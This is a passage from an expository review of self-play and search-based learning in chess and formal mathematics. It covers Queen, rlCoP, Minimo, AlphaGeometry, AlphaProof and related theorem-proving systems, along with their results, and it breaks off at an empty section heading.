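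The Leela network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method of learning from self-play. It is rated nearly 800 points above Gemini and chooses each move in a single pass, without written reasoning. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives the figure of 2987. The gap is not a fair measure of the two ways of learning, because Leela trained only on chess, while Gemini also has to write code and answer medical questions.

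Queen combines the two. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small general language model to the Leela network so that it could use Leela's internal representation of a position as it wrote. They first taught it to answer factual questions about the board, then fine-tuned it on chess explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. They then used a cycle much like AlphaZero's, but with prose in place of numbers. The model explains a position, names three promising moves, and explains the positions that follow from them. Another language model merges the results into a better explanation of the original position. Stockfish screens out explanations with worse moves, and Queen trains on the rest. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

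When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces, the model lost all 32 of its games and its estimated rating was 514. They measured this before the seven rounds of improvement, so it should be compared with Queen's rating at that stage, 1782, rather than with its final 2697, as Novaknown does. The difference is still very large, and it shows how much of Queen's early strength came from Leela, which was trained on self-play.

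Ratings of this kind also depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a separate test in which Queen rated 2354 over 200 games against Stockfish at a reduced setting. The explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol could be replaced. Bhaskar and colleagues trained another version on explanations that a program filled in from templates, using Stockfish's old hand-crafted evaluation. After the same number of training rounds, it rated 2497, compared with 2346 for the version trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations.

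## Experiments in mathematics: starting from axioms alone

AlphaZero started from the rules of its games. The equivalent in mathematics is a list of axioms and rules of inference, and few researchers have started from that alone. The earliest systems in this line of research used no human proofs but still practiced on theorems that people had chosen and stated.

### Human theorems without human proofs

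In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018) replaced the human-designed search strategy of a small automated prover with Monte Carlo tree search. Their system, rlCoP, tries to prove a statement by deriving a contradiction from its negation. After each round of attempts, it learned to predict which steps its searches had favored and which positions had led to proofs, much as AlphaZero does. It used decision trees and hand-made features for these predictions because neural networks were slower and no more accurate.

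The problems came from the library of the proof assistant Mizar. rlCoP trained on 29,272 of them and was then tested on 3,252 new ones, with 200,000 inference steps allowed for each. Choosing steps at random solved 431 of the new problems, and tree search without learning solved 804. The original prover, with its human-designed strategy, solved 1,143. The trained rlCoP solved 1,624, or 50%. Its predictions made each step about four times slower, but even with 20 times as many steps, the original prover solved only 43% of the whole collection.

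rlCoP's rival was a hand-designed program, so the result doesn't reveal what human proofs would have added. The same is true of TacticZero, which Wu, Norrish and colleagues (2021), in *TacticZero*, built for the proof assistant HOL4. Each step in HOL4 is a command called a tactic, such as "simplify" or "use induction". TacticZero learned by REINFORCE which tactic to apply, which earlier theorems to give it, and when to abandon a line of attack. It proved 132 of 268 unseen theorems, while three leading automated provers together proved 112. People supplied the theorems, and the part of the network that reads formulas had already trained on 4,360 definitions and theorems from the HOL4 library.

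HOL4 also has a prover that learned from human proofs, TacticToe, which re-proved 39% of 7,902 theorems (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2018). This score is not comparable with TacticZero's 49%, because Wu and colleagues selected theorems that they knew TacticZero's tactics could prove.

*Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019) made a direct comparison using the proof assistant HOL Light. The table shows the share of 3,225 unseen theorems that each version proved. All four versions used the same type of network.

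| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human proofs | 49.95% |
| Reinforcement learning, no human proofs | 7.0% |
| The same, with help in exploring | 56.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, human proofs and help in exploring | 59.9% |

The hard part was choosing which of roughly 10,000 earlier theorems to cite in a proof step. An untrained network chose badly, so it proved almost nothing and had almost nothing to learn from. To help it, the program used a standard text-search formula to rank earlier theorems by how many uncommon symbols they shared with the current goal, and mixed some of these suggestions with the network's own choices.

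This works because a proof command can succeed even when it is given irrelevant theorems. One of the most common commands still succeeded 87% of the time when Bansal and colleagues added eight random theorems. After each successful proof, the program removed the cited theorems one at a time to find which ones the proof needed, and the network trained on the result.

Reinforcement learning beat imitation here, but it also used far more computation. One run used up to 2,000 provers for five days, or over 25 years of processor time. Adding human proofs still improved the result by 3.6 percentage points. People had also supplied all the statements, in an order that let each proof cite earlier theorems, so the library's writers had already found many of the useful lemmas.

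### Minimo: a prover that sets its own problems

Minimo, the system in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, also worked without human-written statements to prove. Its designers gave it the axioms of one domain at a time: propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, or commutative groups. For many of the axioms, they also specified whether to apply them to known facts or to the goal. A single network of about 8.5 million weights, initialized at random, proposed statements, chose proof steps and estimated whether a position would lead to a proof.

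An untrained network produces random characters, which almost never form a mathematical statement. Minimo therefore restricts the network to continuations that can still lead to a well-formed statement, and chooses among them according to the network's probabilities. For example, after the function "successor of", the next item must be a number or an expression whose value is a number. Fewer than 10% of attempts fail, by reaching the length limit before the statement is complete. The resulting statements are well formed but may be false, as 2 + 1 = 0 is.

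Minimo then attempts each statement with a tree search. When it finds a proof, it measures the difficulty by multiplying the probabilities that its current policy assigns to the steps. A three-step proof with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. The program labels the 10% of proved statements with the least probable proofs "hard", the 50% with the most probable proofs "trivial" and the rest "easy". The network trains on the statements and their labels, and the program then prompts it to generate hard ones. Proofs become more probable as the prover improves, so a statement that was hard in one round may be trivial two rounds later. The standard for "hard" therefore rises with the prover's ability, much as an evenly matched opponent improves along with the player in self-play.

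At first the prover succeeds on only 10–20% of the statements, so successful searches alone would provide very little to learn from. But a failed search can still prove other statements along the way. While trying to show that 2 + 1 = 0, the program may derive 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo deletes the steps that this result didn't need and relabels the search as a successful proof of it. The proof becomes training data for the prover, and the statement gives the conjecturer an example of a true statement of known difficulty. A single search can yield hundreds of examples. In runs without relabeling, the conjecturer drifted toward easy statements, such as 0 = 0 with unnecessary assumptions added.

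A training run consisted of five rounds of 200 conjectures. Over those rounds, the longest proof of a generated conjecture grew from 5 steps to 11 in logic, from 4 to 7 in arithmetic and from 4 to 9 in group theory. Minimo also got better at proving human theorems it had not trained on: a set from Stephen Kleene's logic textbook and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Only the final version of Minimo proved that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1, which requires induction on *m*. Its inductive step took 12 lines, compared with 7 in the designers' own proof. Training on problems that a system invents can therefore help it solve problems that people care about, at least at the level of first exercises.

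Minimo's hardest theorem in group theory has almost no content, although its proof takes nine steps. It states that if *e* = (*g*<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, then *e*<sup>2</sup> = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>2</sup>))), where *e* is the identity element. Minimo could not cite its own earlier results, so the easiest way to make a problem harder was to make the statement longer.

### Keeping useful theorems

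Without lemmas, a system soon reaches theorems whose proofs are too long for it to find. To build a library of lemmas, it has to decide which theorems are worth keeping. In *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) added two tests of a theorem's value to Minimo's cycle: whether later proofs reuse it, and whether having it available makes the policy more likely to find other proofs. To check whether the results would be useful outside the system, they asked a language model whether the theorems appeared useful.

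That is a weak test, because a theorem can look useful without helping to prove anything. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) measured whether discovered theorems help with proofs. The system works in propositional logic with three axioms and one rule, modus ponens, which derives *Y* from *X* and "*X* implies *Y*". The program keeps a stack of formulas, and each action either puts an axiom on the stack or applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. Whenever the stack holds a single formula, the program has proved it, whatever the original goal was. Like Minimo, it trains on these accidental successes.

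An attempt lasts at most seven actions, and even "*A* implies *A*" takes five. After each generation of training, the program therefore turns some of its theorems into new actions, so that one action can replace a whole proof. It first discards theorems that are special cases of others. It then ranks the rest by an estimate of how reliably the current policy can prove them again:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m+1}{n+2}$$

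where *n* is the number of attempts and *m* the number of successes. A theorem that the policy proved once in eight attempts has an estimate of 0.2. The program keeps the theorems with the lowest estimates, because a lemma saves the most work when its proof is hard to find again.

Over six generations, the system discovered tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38 as lemmas. It found proofs for 30% of 30 textbook problems from Kleene, which it had not trained on. OpenAI's GPT-5 at its highest setting solved about 23% with one attempt at each, but the comparison is loose because Ota and colleagues' system made more than a million attempts during training. GPT-5 solved more of the problems when the researchers included the 38 lemmas in its instructions. One lemma, which any logician would recognize, is that anything follows from a contradiction. Others have no obvious interest, but GPT-5 still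 used them.

A theorem can have value beyond its usefulness in later proofs. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search to find formulas that score how interesting a mathematical object is. A language model proposed the formulas, so the scoring method again depended on human writing.

### Rediscovering homology

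Mathematicians also invent concepts. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could arrive at homology, a central idea of topology, from data about polyhedra. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that the numbers of vertices (*V*), edges (*E*) and faces (*F*) of any polyhedron satisfy *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A tetrahedron gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, but a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame gives 0 because it has a hole.

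Homology accounts for the difference with three "Betti numbers". For closed surfaces such as the sphere and the torus, *b*<sub>0</sub> counts separate pieces, *b*<sub>1</sub> is twice the number of holes, and *b*<sub>2</sub> is 1 if the surface is in one piece. Henri Poincaré showed in 1895 that

$$V - E + F = b_0 - b_1 + b_2$$

The right side is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a sphere and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for a torus, the surface of a ring.

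Aggarwal and colleagues gave the program the ingredients for both sides of this equation, but neither side itself. They described each surface by two matrices, the first recording the vertices at the ends of each edge and the second recording the edges around each triangle. The program received the height, width, rank and nullity of each matrix, which are standard quantities in linear algebra. *b*<sub>1</sub> is the nullity of the first matrix minus the rank of the second, which for a tetrahedron is 3 − 3 = 0. The researchers also supplied arithmetic and logical symbols, code that translated formulas into Lean, and some facts for the prover to assume. In the simplest experiment, these facts included *b*<sub>0</sub> = 1 and *b*<sub>2</sub> = 1. They acknowledge that using such matrices to describe shapes was itself a breakthrough.

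Two agents compete in the system. The conjecturer controls a program that fits formulas to the data, and it earns its largest reward when a prover verifies one of the formulas. The skeptic decides which surfaces the conjecturer can see and loses when a proof succeeds. The team removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows the results for spheres and tori.

| Version | Statements containing *V* − *E* + *F* | Statements containing *b*<sub>1</sub> | Proved statements containing either |
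|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for proofs | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No skeptic | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Formula fitting alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Formula fitting alone found neither quantity in 750 statements, so the task was not trivial even with the ingredients supplied. Rewarding proofs did not change how often *V* − *E* + *F* appeared but clearly raised the rate for *b*<sub>1</sub>. This fits the history, in which Euler noticed the first pattern in examples and later mathematicians developed homology while working on proofs. The evidence is still limited because the team estimated its margins of error from 15 test episodes, so those margins don't account for how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

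The best statements connect the two ideas only weakly. One amounts to "if *b*<sub>1</sub> = 0, then *V* − *E* + *F* is not 0". Only one of the examples that Aggarwal and colleagues list contains Euler's exact formula, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. It assumes both *b*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *b*<sub>1</sub> = 2, so it is true only because its assumptions contradict each other.

The team also gave the sphere and torus data to language models and asked for an interesting formula. With six mildly suggestive prompts, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized homology in 12 of 60 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. With a strong hint about "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all 10 runs and Astra in one. The models' task differed from the system's because they had to explain what the numbers meant, while the system only produced formulas, which people then interpreted.

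### AlphaGeometry: a hundred million synthetic theorems

The strongest mathematical system trained without human proofs is AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues described in *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (2024). Its deduction engine, built from rules that people wrote, derives everything it can from a diagram. When the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests new points to add. This model started from random weights and was trained on no human text.

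An auxiliary point is a point that a solver adds to the figure given in a problem. Suppose a triangle *ABC* has *AB* = *AC*, and the task is to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. One proof adds the midpoint *D* of *BC*. The three sides of triangle *ABD* then equal the corresponding sides of triangle *ACD*, so their angles match. *D* is not in the original problem, and the solver could have added infinitely many other points. Proofs outside geometry are hard to find because they involve the same unlimited choice, but in geometry most of that choice is confined to adding auxiliary points.

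The DeepMind team made its training examples by working backward:

1. A program draws a random diagram, such as a triangle with two equal sides and the midpoint of the third.
2. The engine derives every fact it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, the program traces back through the derivation to find the steps and starting conditions that it depends on. This is called traceback.
4. If the proof uses a point that isn't needed to state the theorem, the program moves that point from the problem to the solution.

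In the example, the fact about the angles involves only *A*, *B* and *C*, but its derivation uses *D*. The training example therefore gives the triangle as the problem and "add the midpoint of *BC*" as the first step of the solution. The program never had to search for *D*, because it had drawn that point by chance before there was any theorem to prove.

This process produced about 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, of which some 9 million needed auxiliary points. To solve a new problem, the engine first derives what it can. If it doesn't reach the goal, the language model proposes a point and the engine runs again on the larger diagram, and the two keep alternating in this way.

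AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2022. An average gold medalist would have solved 25.9, and the best earlier program solved 10. Much of AlphaGeometry's strength came from its hand-built engine, which solved 14 without the language model and 18 with human-designed rules for adding points. *Wu's Method Can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), by Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, later reported that older algebraic and deductive methods together solve 21 of the 30 on a laptop, without any learning. The test excluded about a quarter of the olympiads' geometry problems because AlphaGeometry's formal language could not express them.

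AlphaGeometry 2 had a richer language than the original AlphaGeometry, a much faster engine, a larger language model based on Gemini and more synthetic data. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues report that it solved 42 of 50 problems, covering all the olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024. The original would have solved 27. AlphaGeometry 2's language still could not express six of the eight problems it missed. It also solved the geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad, as part of the silver-medal entry with AlphaProof.

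Neither version of AlphaGeometry learned by self-play. The program generated its theorems before training began, so nothing the language model learned could affect them. Minimo, by contrast, adjusts the difficulty of its problems to its own ability. AlphaGeometry did not need this adjustment because its random diagrams already produced theorems of widely varying difficulty.

Geometry suits this approach unusually well. Almost any random diagram is a consistent set of assumptions, and a diagram with a few points has a limited number of facts about equal angles, parallel lines and the like, so the engine can derive them quickly. In most of mathematics, no program can list the interesting consequences of a set of assumptions. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* makes the same distinction, noting that Minimo works with any set of axioms while AlphaGeometry depends on a solver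 made for one subject.

### Limits of compute and limits of method

The table compares the systems by what people gave them to practice on and how much training they had.

| System | Human statements in training | Scale of training | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| rlCoP | 29,272 | Up to ten rounds of proof attempts | Half of new library theorems |
| TacticZero | About 1,070 | Two weeks on one graphics processor | Half of new library theorems |
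| Bansal and colleagues | 10,214 | Five days on 2,000 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors | 56% of new library theorems |
| Minimo | None | 8 to 16 hours on one graphics processor | First exercises in logic and arithmetic |
| Ota and colleagues | None | 1.2 million attempts of up to seven steps | 9 of 30 textbook problems in logic |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | None | A laptop | Weak links between known concepts |
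| AlphaGeometry | None | 100 million synthetic theorems | Olympiad geometry |

The first three systems worked on serious mathematics. HOL Light's library, for example, includes the fundamental theorem of calculus. But people had chosen the theorems and arranged them in a helpful order. Of the systems that were given no statements written by people, only AlphaGeometry got beyond introductory material, and only in geometry. None of the seven has settled an open research problem, while language models trained on human mathematics have settled many.

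Scale explains some of this gap. Minimo attempted 1,000 conjectures in a run, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. Minimo's progress slowed in the last rounds, but five rounds are too few to tell whether it would have stopped. Ota and colleagues fixed the number of lemmas for each generation in advance, from 20 down to none, so the small size of their library doesn't show that the system was unable to find more.

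More computation would not remove the other obstacles. Minimo has no way to store lemmas, and the program that lists its possible proof steps becomes very slow when there are many theorems to cite. Ota and colleagues solved the lemma problem, but only in a logic so simple that a computer can test any statement with a truth table. Neither system has a way to favor deep theorems over complicated ones, except by the difficulty of a proof or its use as a lemma. Method can also matter a great deal. Bansal and colleagues raised their prover's score from 7% to 56% by adding a simple text-search formula.

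An experiment that would separate these explanations would start a system from random weights and the axioms of a logic broad enough for most of mathematics, such as Lean's. The system would propose its own statements, keep its own library and train with about as much compute as AlphaZero. Researchers would compare it with an identical network that also learned from human proofs. No group has published such an experiment. The largest projects since then have started from human problems or from language models already trained on human mathematics.

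## Experiments in mathematics: human problems, machine-found proofs

AlphaProof is the best-known attempt to bring AlphaZero's method to mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, call it an "AlphaZero-inspired" agent. DeepMind gave it human text, proofs and problems rather than starting it from axioms, then had it find its own proofs of those problems by search.

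### Training AlphaProof

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It takes in the current state of a Lean proof, meaning the facts available and the goals still to prove. It outputs proposals for the next tactic, along with a value estimate. DeepMind trained it in three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The network learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, about a twentieth of what Olmo 3 used, though it went over the text many times.
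2. **Imitation.** It learned to predict which tactic a person had used in each of 300,000 proof states from Mathlib.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** It searched for proofs of a very large number of statements and trained on the proofs it found.

The third stage needed far more formal statements than people had written. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). This produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem, according to *Nature*'s press release on the paper.

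A language model makes mistakes in this kind of translation, but a mistranslated exercise can still be useful for training. Suppose an exercise asks for a proof that *n*² + *n* is always even, and the translation says *n*² + 1 instead. The new statement is false, because *n* = 2 gives 5, but AlphaProof can disprove it and Lean can check the disproof. AlphaProof spent half its attempts trying to disprove statements. An accurate translation matters much more when someone wants the answer to a particular problem, and people translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

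The search is a version of AlphaZero's tree search adapted to proofs. Since a proof state has no finite list of legal moves, the network generates six candidate tactics, and then more at states the search visits often. A tactic can also split a goal into several. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an inductive step, and the search must prove both. One hard subgoal can therefore make a promising tactic fail, much as one strong reply by the opponent can make a promising move fail in chess.

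DeepMind gave AlphaProof a "matchmaker" in place of an evenly matched opponent. This program decides which statements to attempt and how long to search. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, statements classed as interesting get full weight, undecided ones get a tenth of that, those the prover reliably proves get a thousandth, and those it has disproved get none. The first attempt at a statement is limited to 250 simulations, so easy statements take little compute. Each failure raises the limit by 17%, up to a cap of 16,000, which a statement reaches after 27 failures.

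Human proofs stayed in use throughout. Even during reinforcement learning, a tenth of the training examples came from Mathlib.

### A proof by AlphaProof

Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad gives four real numbers with *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1, and asks for a proof that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$$

AlphaProof's proof takes only a few lines of Lean. It first cites a theorem in Mathlib, the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which gives

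$$a^a b^b c^c d^d \le a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$$

This removes the awkward exponents and leaves an inequality between polynomials. To prove it, AlphaProof calls a tactic that searches for a combination of known facts that implies the goal, and gives the tactic hints about the cubes of *a* − *b*, *b* − *c*, *c* − *d* and 1 − *a*.

People had written both the theorem and the tactic. AlphaProof picked the theorem out of a vast library, applied it with the right weights and found hints that let the tactic finish. Many of its longer proofs are very hard to read, because nothing in the training rewarded clarity.

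### Practicing on variants of one problem

AlphaProof keeps training while it tries to solve the hardest problems. A language model writes variants of the target problem, sometimes millions of them, and the prover runs its usual cycle of search and training on the variants and the target together. If a problem asks for all functions that satisfy some equation, a variant might assume that the function is increasing, or ask only for its value at zero. Hubert and colleagues call this method test-time reinforcement learning.

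Separate attempts at a proof normally share nothing. In *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2024) calls independent searches a wasteful use of resources. A tree search does somewhat better because attempts that begin the same way share their opening steps, but a trick that works in one branch doesn't help in another. Updating the network's weights after each success lets every later attempt use what the network has learned.

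The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved in four of the eight subject groups that Hubert and colleagues report. A processor-day is one day of computing on one of Google's specialized chips.

| Method and computation per problem | Olympiad algebra | Olympiad combinatorics | Olympiad number theory | Putnam number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 processor-minutes | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% | 27.2% |
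| Search, 12 processor-hours | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% | 39.5% |
| Training on variants, 50 processor-days | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% | 57.6% |
| Training on variants, 500 processor-days | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% | 66.7% |

These results do not cleanly separate the benefit of learning from that of extra computation, because they include no plain search lasting 50 days. There is some indirect evidence that learning helped. The step from two minutes to 12 hours multiplied the computation by 360, and the step to training on variants multiplied it by only 100, yet the second step brought the larger gain in five of the eight groups. Combinatorics stayed difficult at every level, and a 360,000-fold increase in computation did not double the share of problems solved.

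At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold. Google DeepMind reports that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

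AlphaProof also needed help finding the answers. Lean can check a proof that a set contains all the solutions to an equation, but someone has to propose the set. According to a passage from the paper, quoted in a forum thread started by one of its authors (Wieser, 2025, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*), Gemini 1.5 Pro used Python and hand-written examples to generate hundreds of candidate answers for four of the problems, and the right answer was among them each time. AlphaProof therefore had the correct answer available for Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, but still found no proof.

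### Which part is AlphaZero

The next table sets AlphaProof's five human inputs beside what machines added.

| Input | Supplied by people | Added by machines |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Lean's logic and Mathlib's definitions | None |
| Problems | About one million, in ordinary language | 80 million translations, plus variants of the hardest problems |
| Worked examples | 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib | A store of 60 million steps from AlphaProof's own proofs |
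| General text | Code and mathematical writing | None |
| Scoring | Lean's proof checker | None |

The cycle that produced the 60 million steps, 200 for every human one, comes from AlphaZero. The mathematical literature supplied nearly everything the cycle worked on, including the theorems that the proofs cite, and gave the network a good enough starting point to find its first proofs. The Mathlib examples may have mattered mostly at the beginning. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, human proofs added only a few percentage points once the prover had another way to explore.

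### Conjecturers that lose their way

AlphaProof's main training used a fixed collection of statements. A prover trained on such a collection eventually runs out of statements it can learn from, because it has mastered some and cannot prove the rest. This happens in expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts every problem, trains on its correct proofs and tries again.

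Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (2025) adds a conjecturer to this loop. The conjecturer takes a statement the prover has already proved and writes a related one for the prover to attempt. Chen and Li's framework also moves from known theorems to related ones. The starting statements come from people, and both roles use a language model that has already learned Lean.

Bailey and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, examined what happens when such loops run for a long time. Most of these systems reward the conjecturer only according to how often the prover succeeds. The reward is highest for statements that the prover can prove but rarely does. A conjecturer can produce them by finding the next step toward harder mathematics, but complicating an easy statement also works and takes less skill. Training strengthens whichever habit is rewarded, which explains the drift toward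 long "A or B" statements.

Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, changes two things. The conjecturer starts from a problem that the prover has *not* solved and tries to write a simpler statement that would help with it. A third copy of the language model, called the Guide, then grades the new statement. It scores relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if any assumption is unnecessary and 0 otherwise. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the grade is zero. Otherwise it is

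$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2-\text{complexity}) + (1-\text{redundancy})\bigr)$$

The conjecturer's reward is this grade multiplied by 1 minus the prover's success rate. The reward is zero if the prover never succeeds, or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

A classic inequality shows the effect. Suppose the unsolved target, or seed theorem, says that the sides *a*, *b* and *c* of any triangle satisfy

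$$a^2(b+c-a)+b^2(c+a-b)+c^2(a+b-c) \le 3abc$$

A useful variant states the same inequality for numbers with *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* > 0. The right side minus the left side equals

$$(a-b)\bigl[a(a-c)-b(b-c)\bigr] + c(a-c)(b-c)$$

With the numbers in this order, neither term can be negative, so the variant is true. It also implies the target, because swapping the sides doesn't change the inequality, so they can always be labeled in descending order. Bailey and colleagues show a similar case from their own run, in which the conjecturer learned to assume an order for the side lengths in a problem that requires splitting into cases.

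An example of a useless variant would be the statement that the sides of any triangle satisfy at least one of three conditions: (*a* − *b*)(*b* − *c*) > 5, *a*² + *b*² = 2*c*² + 1, or *a*² + *b*² + *c*² < 2(*ab* + *bc* + *ca*). The statement is true because every triangle satisfies the third condition. The first two only make the proof harder to find, and proving the statement doesn't help prove the target.

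Suppose the prover succeeds on each of two variants in two of eight attempts. Based on the success rate alone, both variants earn 0.75. If the Guide gives the first variant 5 for relevance and finds no complexity or redundancy, its grade is 8 and its reward is 6. The second variant joins three unrelated conditions with "or", so its grade and reward are both zero.

### What the Guide gained

Bailey and colleagues ran the method on 3,323 problems, ranging from school exercises to undergraduate mathematics. Earlier researchers had translated these problems automatically into Lean. All three roles started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights that had already gone through large-scale reinforcement learning in Lean. The prover attempted each problem eight times in every round.

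After 6.3 million generated attempts, the small model had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four attempts per problem. This is a striking result for the method, but it isn't a fair comparison of the models, because the small one had trained on these same problems for close to 200 rounds and its score counts every problem it solved at any point.

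The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative because both runs started from the same model and the same problems. Based on curves fitted to the results, the share of problems solved in the long run would be 7% higher with self-play. The self-play run also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that the ordinary run never solved. This somewhat overstates the advantage of self-play, since the team chose those problems because the ordinary run had failed on them, and the self-play run was twice as long. The new method also overtook the Self-play Theorem Prover, but only after about a million attempts.

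Removing parts of the system showed which ones mattered:

- When the conjecturer no longer worked from unsolved problems and had no Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. It produced plenty of difficult, provable statements, but they did not help with the targets.
- When only the Guide was missing, the conjecturer's conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The estimated long-run share of problems solved fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. The team treats gaps below 1.1% with caution, so this one is only a little beyond the uncertainty of the fit.
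- When the conjecturer did not train at all, the prover soon mastered the kinds of statement it could write. Self-play still beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but by less. AlphaProof's training on variants also uses a fixed language model as its conjecturer.

Starting from unsolved problems therefore appears to matter more than the Guide's judgments, at least at this scale. The prover's training method also mattered. With one popular method, the prover quickly became so predictable that it proved a given statement either every time or never. The conjecturer received no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

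Human judgment also enters self-play through the Guide. Bailey and colleagues wrote its grading rules after a long trial run in which they read the generated statements and told the Guide to penalize the flaws they found. The Guide does not train during self-play, but they expect that harder problems will require one that learns which intermediate statements help.

### AlphaProof Nexus

By 2026 DeepMind was using AlphaProof as a tool for a more general language model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework called AlphaProof Nexus and its tests on open problems.

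The input is a Lean file that states a theorem but has "sorry", a placeholder Lean accepts for any missing proof, instead of a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean reports errors, and the model tries again. It can break the theorem into lemmas, leave "sorry" in some of them and return to those later. At the end of a session, it writes notes in the file for the next session. The proof is complete when the file compiles without "sorry" and a separate check confirms that the theorem has not changed.

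The team built four versions of the agent. The basic version has only the language model and Lean. The second can also send a lemma to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. The third instead adds a shared pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper language model ranks by how promising they look. The agent converts these rankings into Elo ratings and uses a formula related to the one in AlphaZero's search to choose which partial proof to work on next. The fourth, the full agent, has both AlphaProof and the shared pool.

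Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on 353 open problems from the collection associated with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of questions in number theory and combinatorics. These were all the open problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by early February 2026, so DeepMind did not pick favorable cases, though some kinds of problem are easier to translate than others. The agent solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, excluding what the team spent on the other 344.

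Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. They ask how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members. For the first, the agent built a set that has at least a fixed multiple of √*N* members up to every large number *N*. The proof is short enough to follow:

1. The set consists of widely separated blocks. All members of a block lie between some number *P* and 1.1*P*.
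2. Take three members *a*, *b* and *c* of the same block, with *a* the smallest. Then *b* + *c* is greater than 2*a* but at most 2.2*P*, which is less than 3*a*. So *a* does not divide *b* + *c*.
3. Each block has its own odd prime *p*. Every member of the block is a multiple of *p*, and every member of every later block leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*.
4. If *a* is in one block and *b* or *c* is in a later one, then *b* + *c* leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by *p*. It is not a multiple of *p*, so it cannot be a multiple of *a*.

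The agent's version also kept evenly spaced triples out of each block to exclude *b* + *c* = 2*a*, but this is unnecessary because *b* and *c* are both larger than *a*. Step 3 relies on the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard textbook result, and the new part of the proof was the way it combined its ingredients.

The second test used conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists sequences and their known or suspected properties. Gemini selected 500 conjectures and translated them into Lean, and 492 remained usable. To catch bad translations, the team made the agent first prove that each formal definition gives the correct opening terms of its sequence. The agent then proved 44 of the conjectures, and a manual review confirmed that those were correctly translated and previously unproven.

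The agent also settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years, and proved a conjecture in graph theory that a computer program called Graffiti had proposed 30 years earlier, in 1996.

### How much AlphaProof contributed

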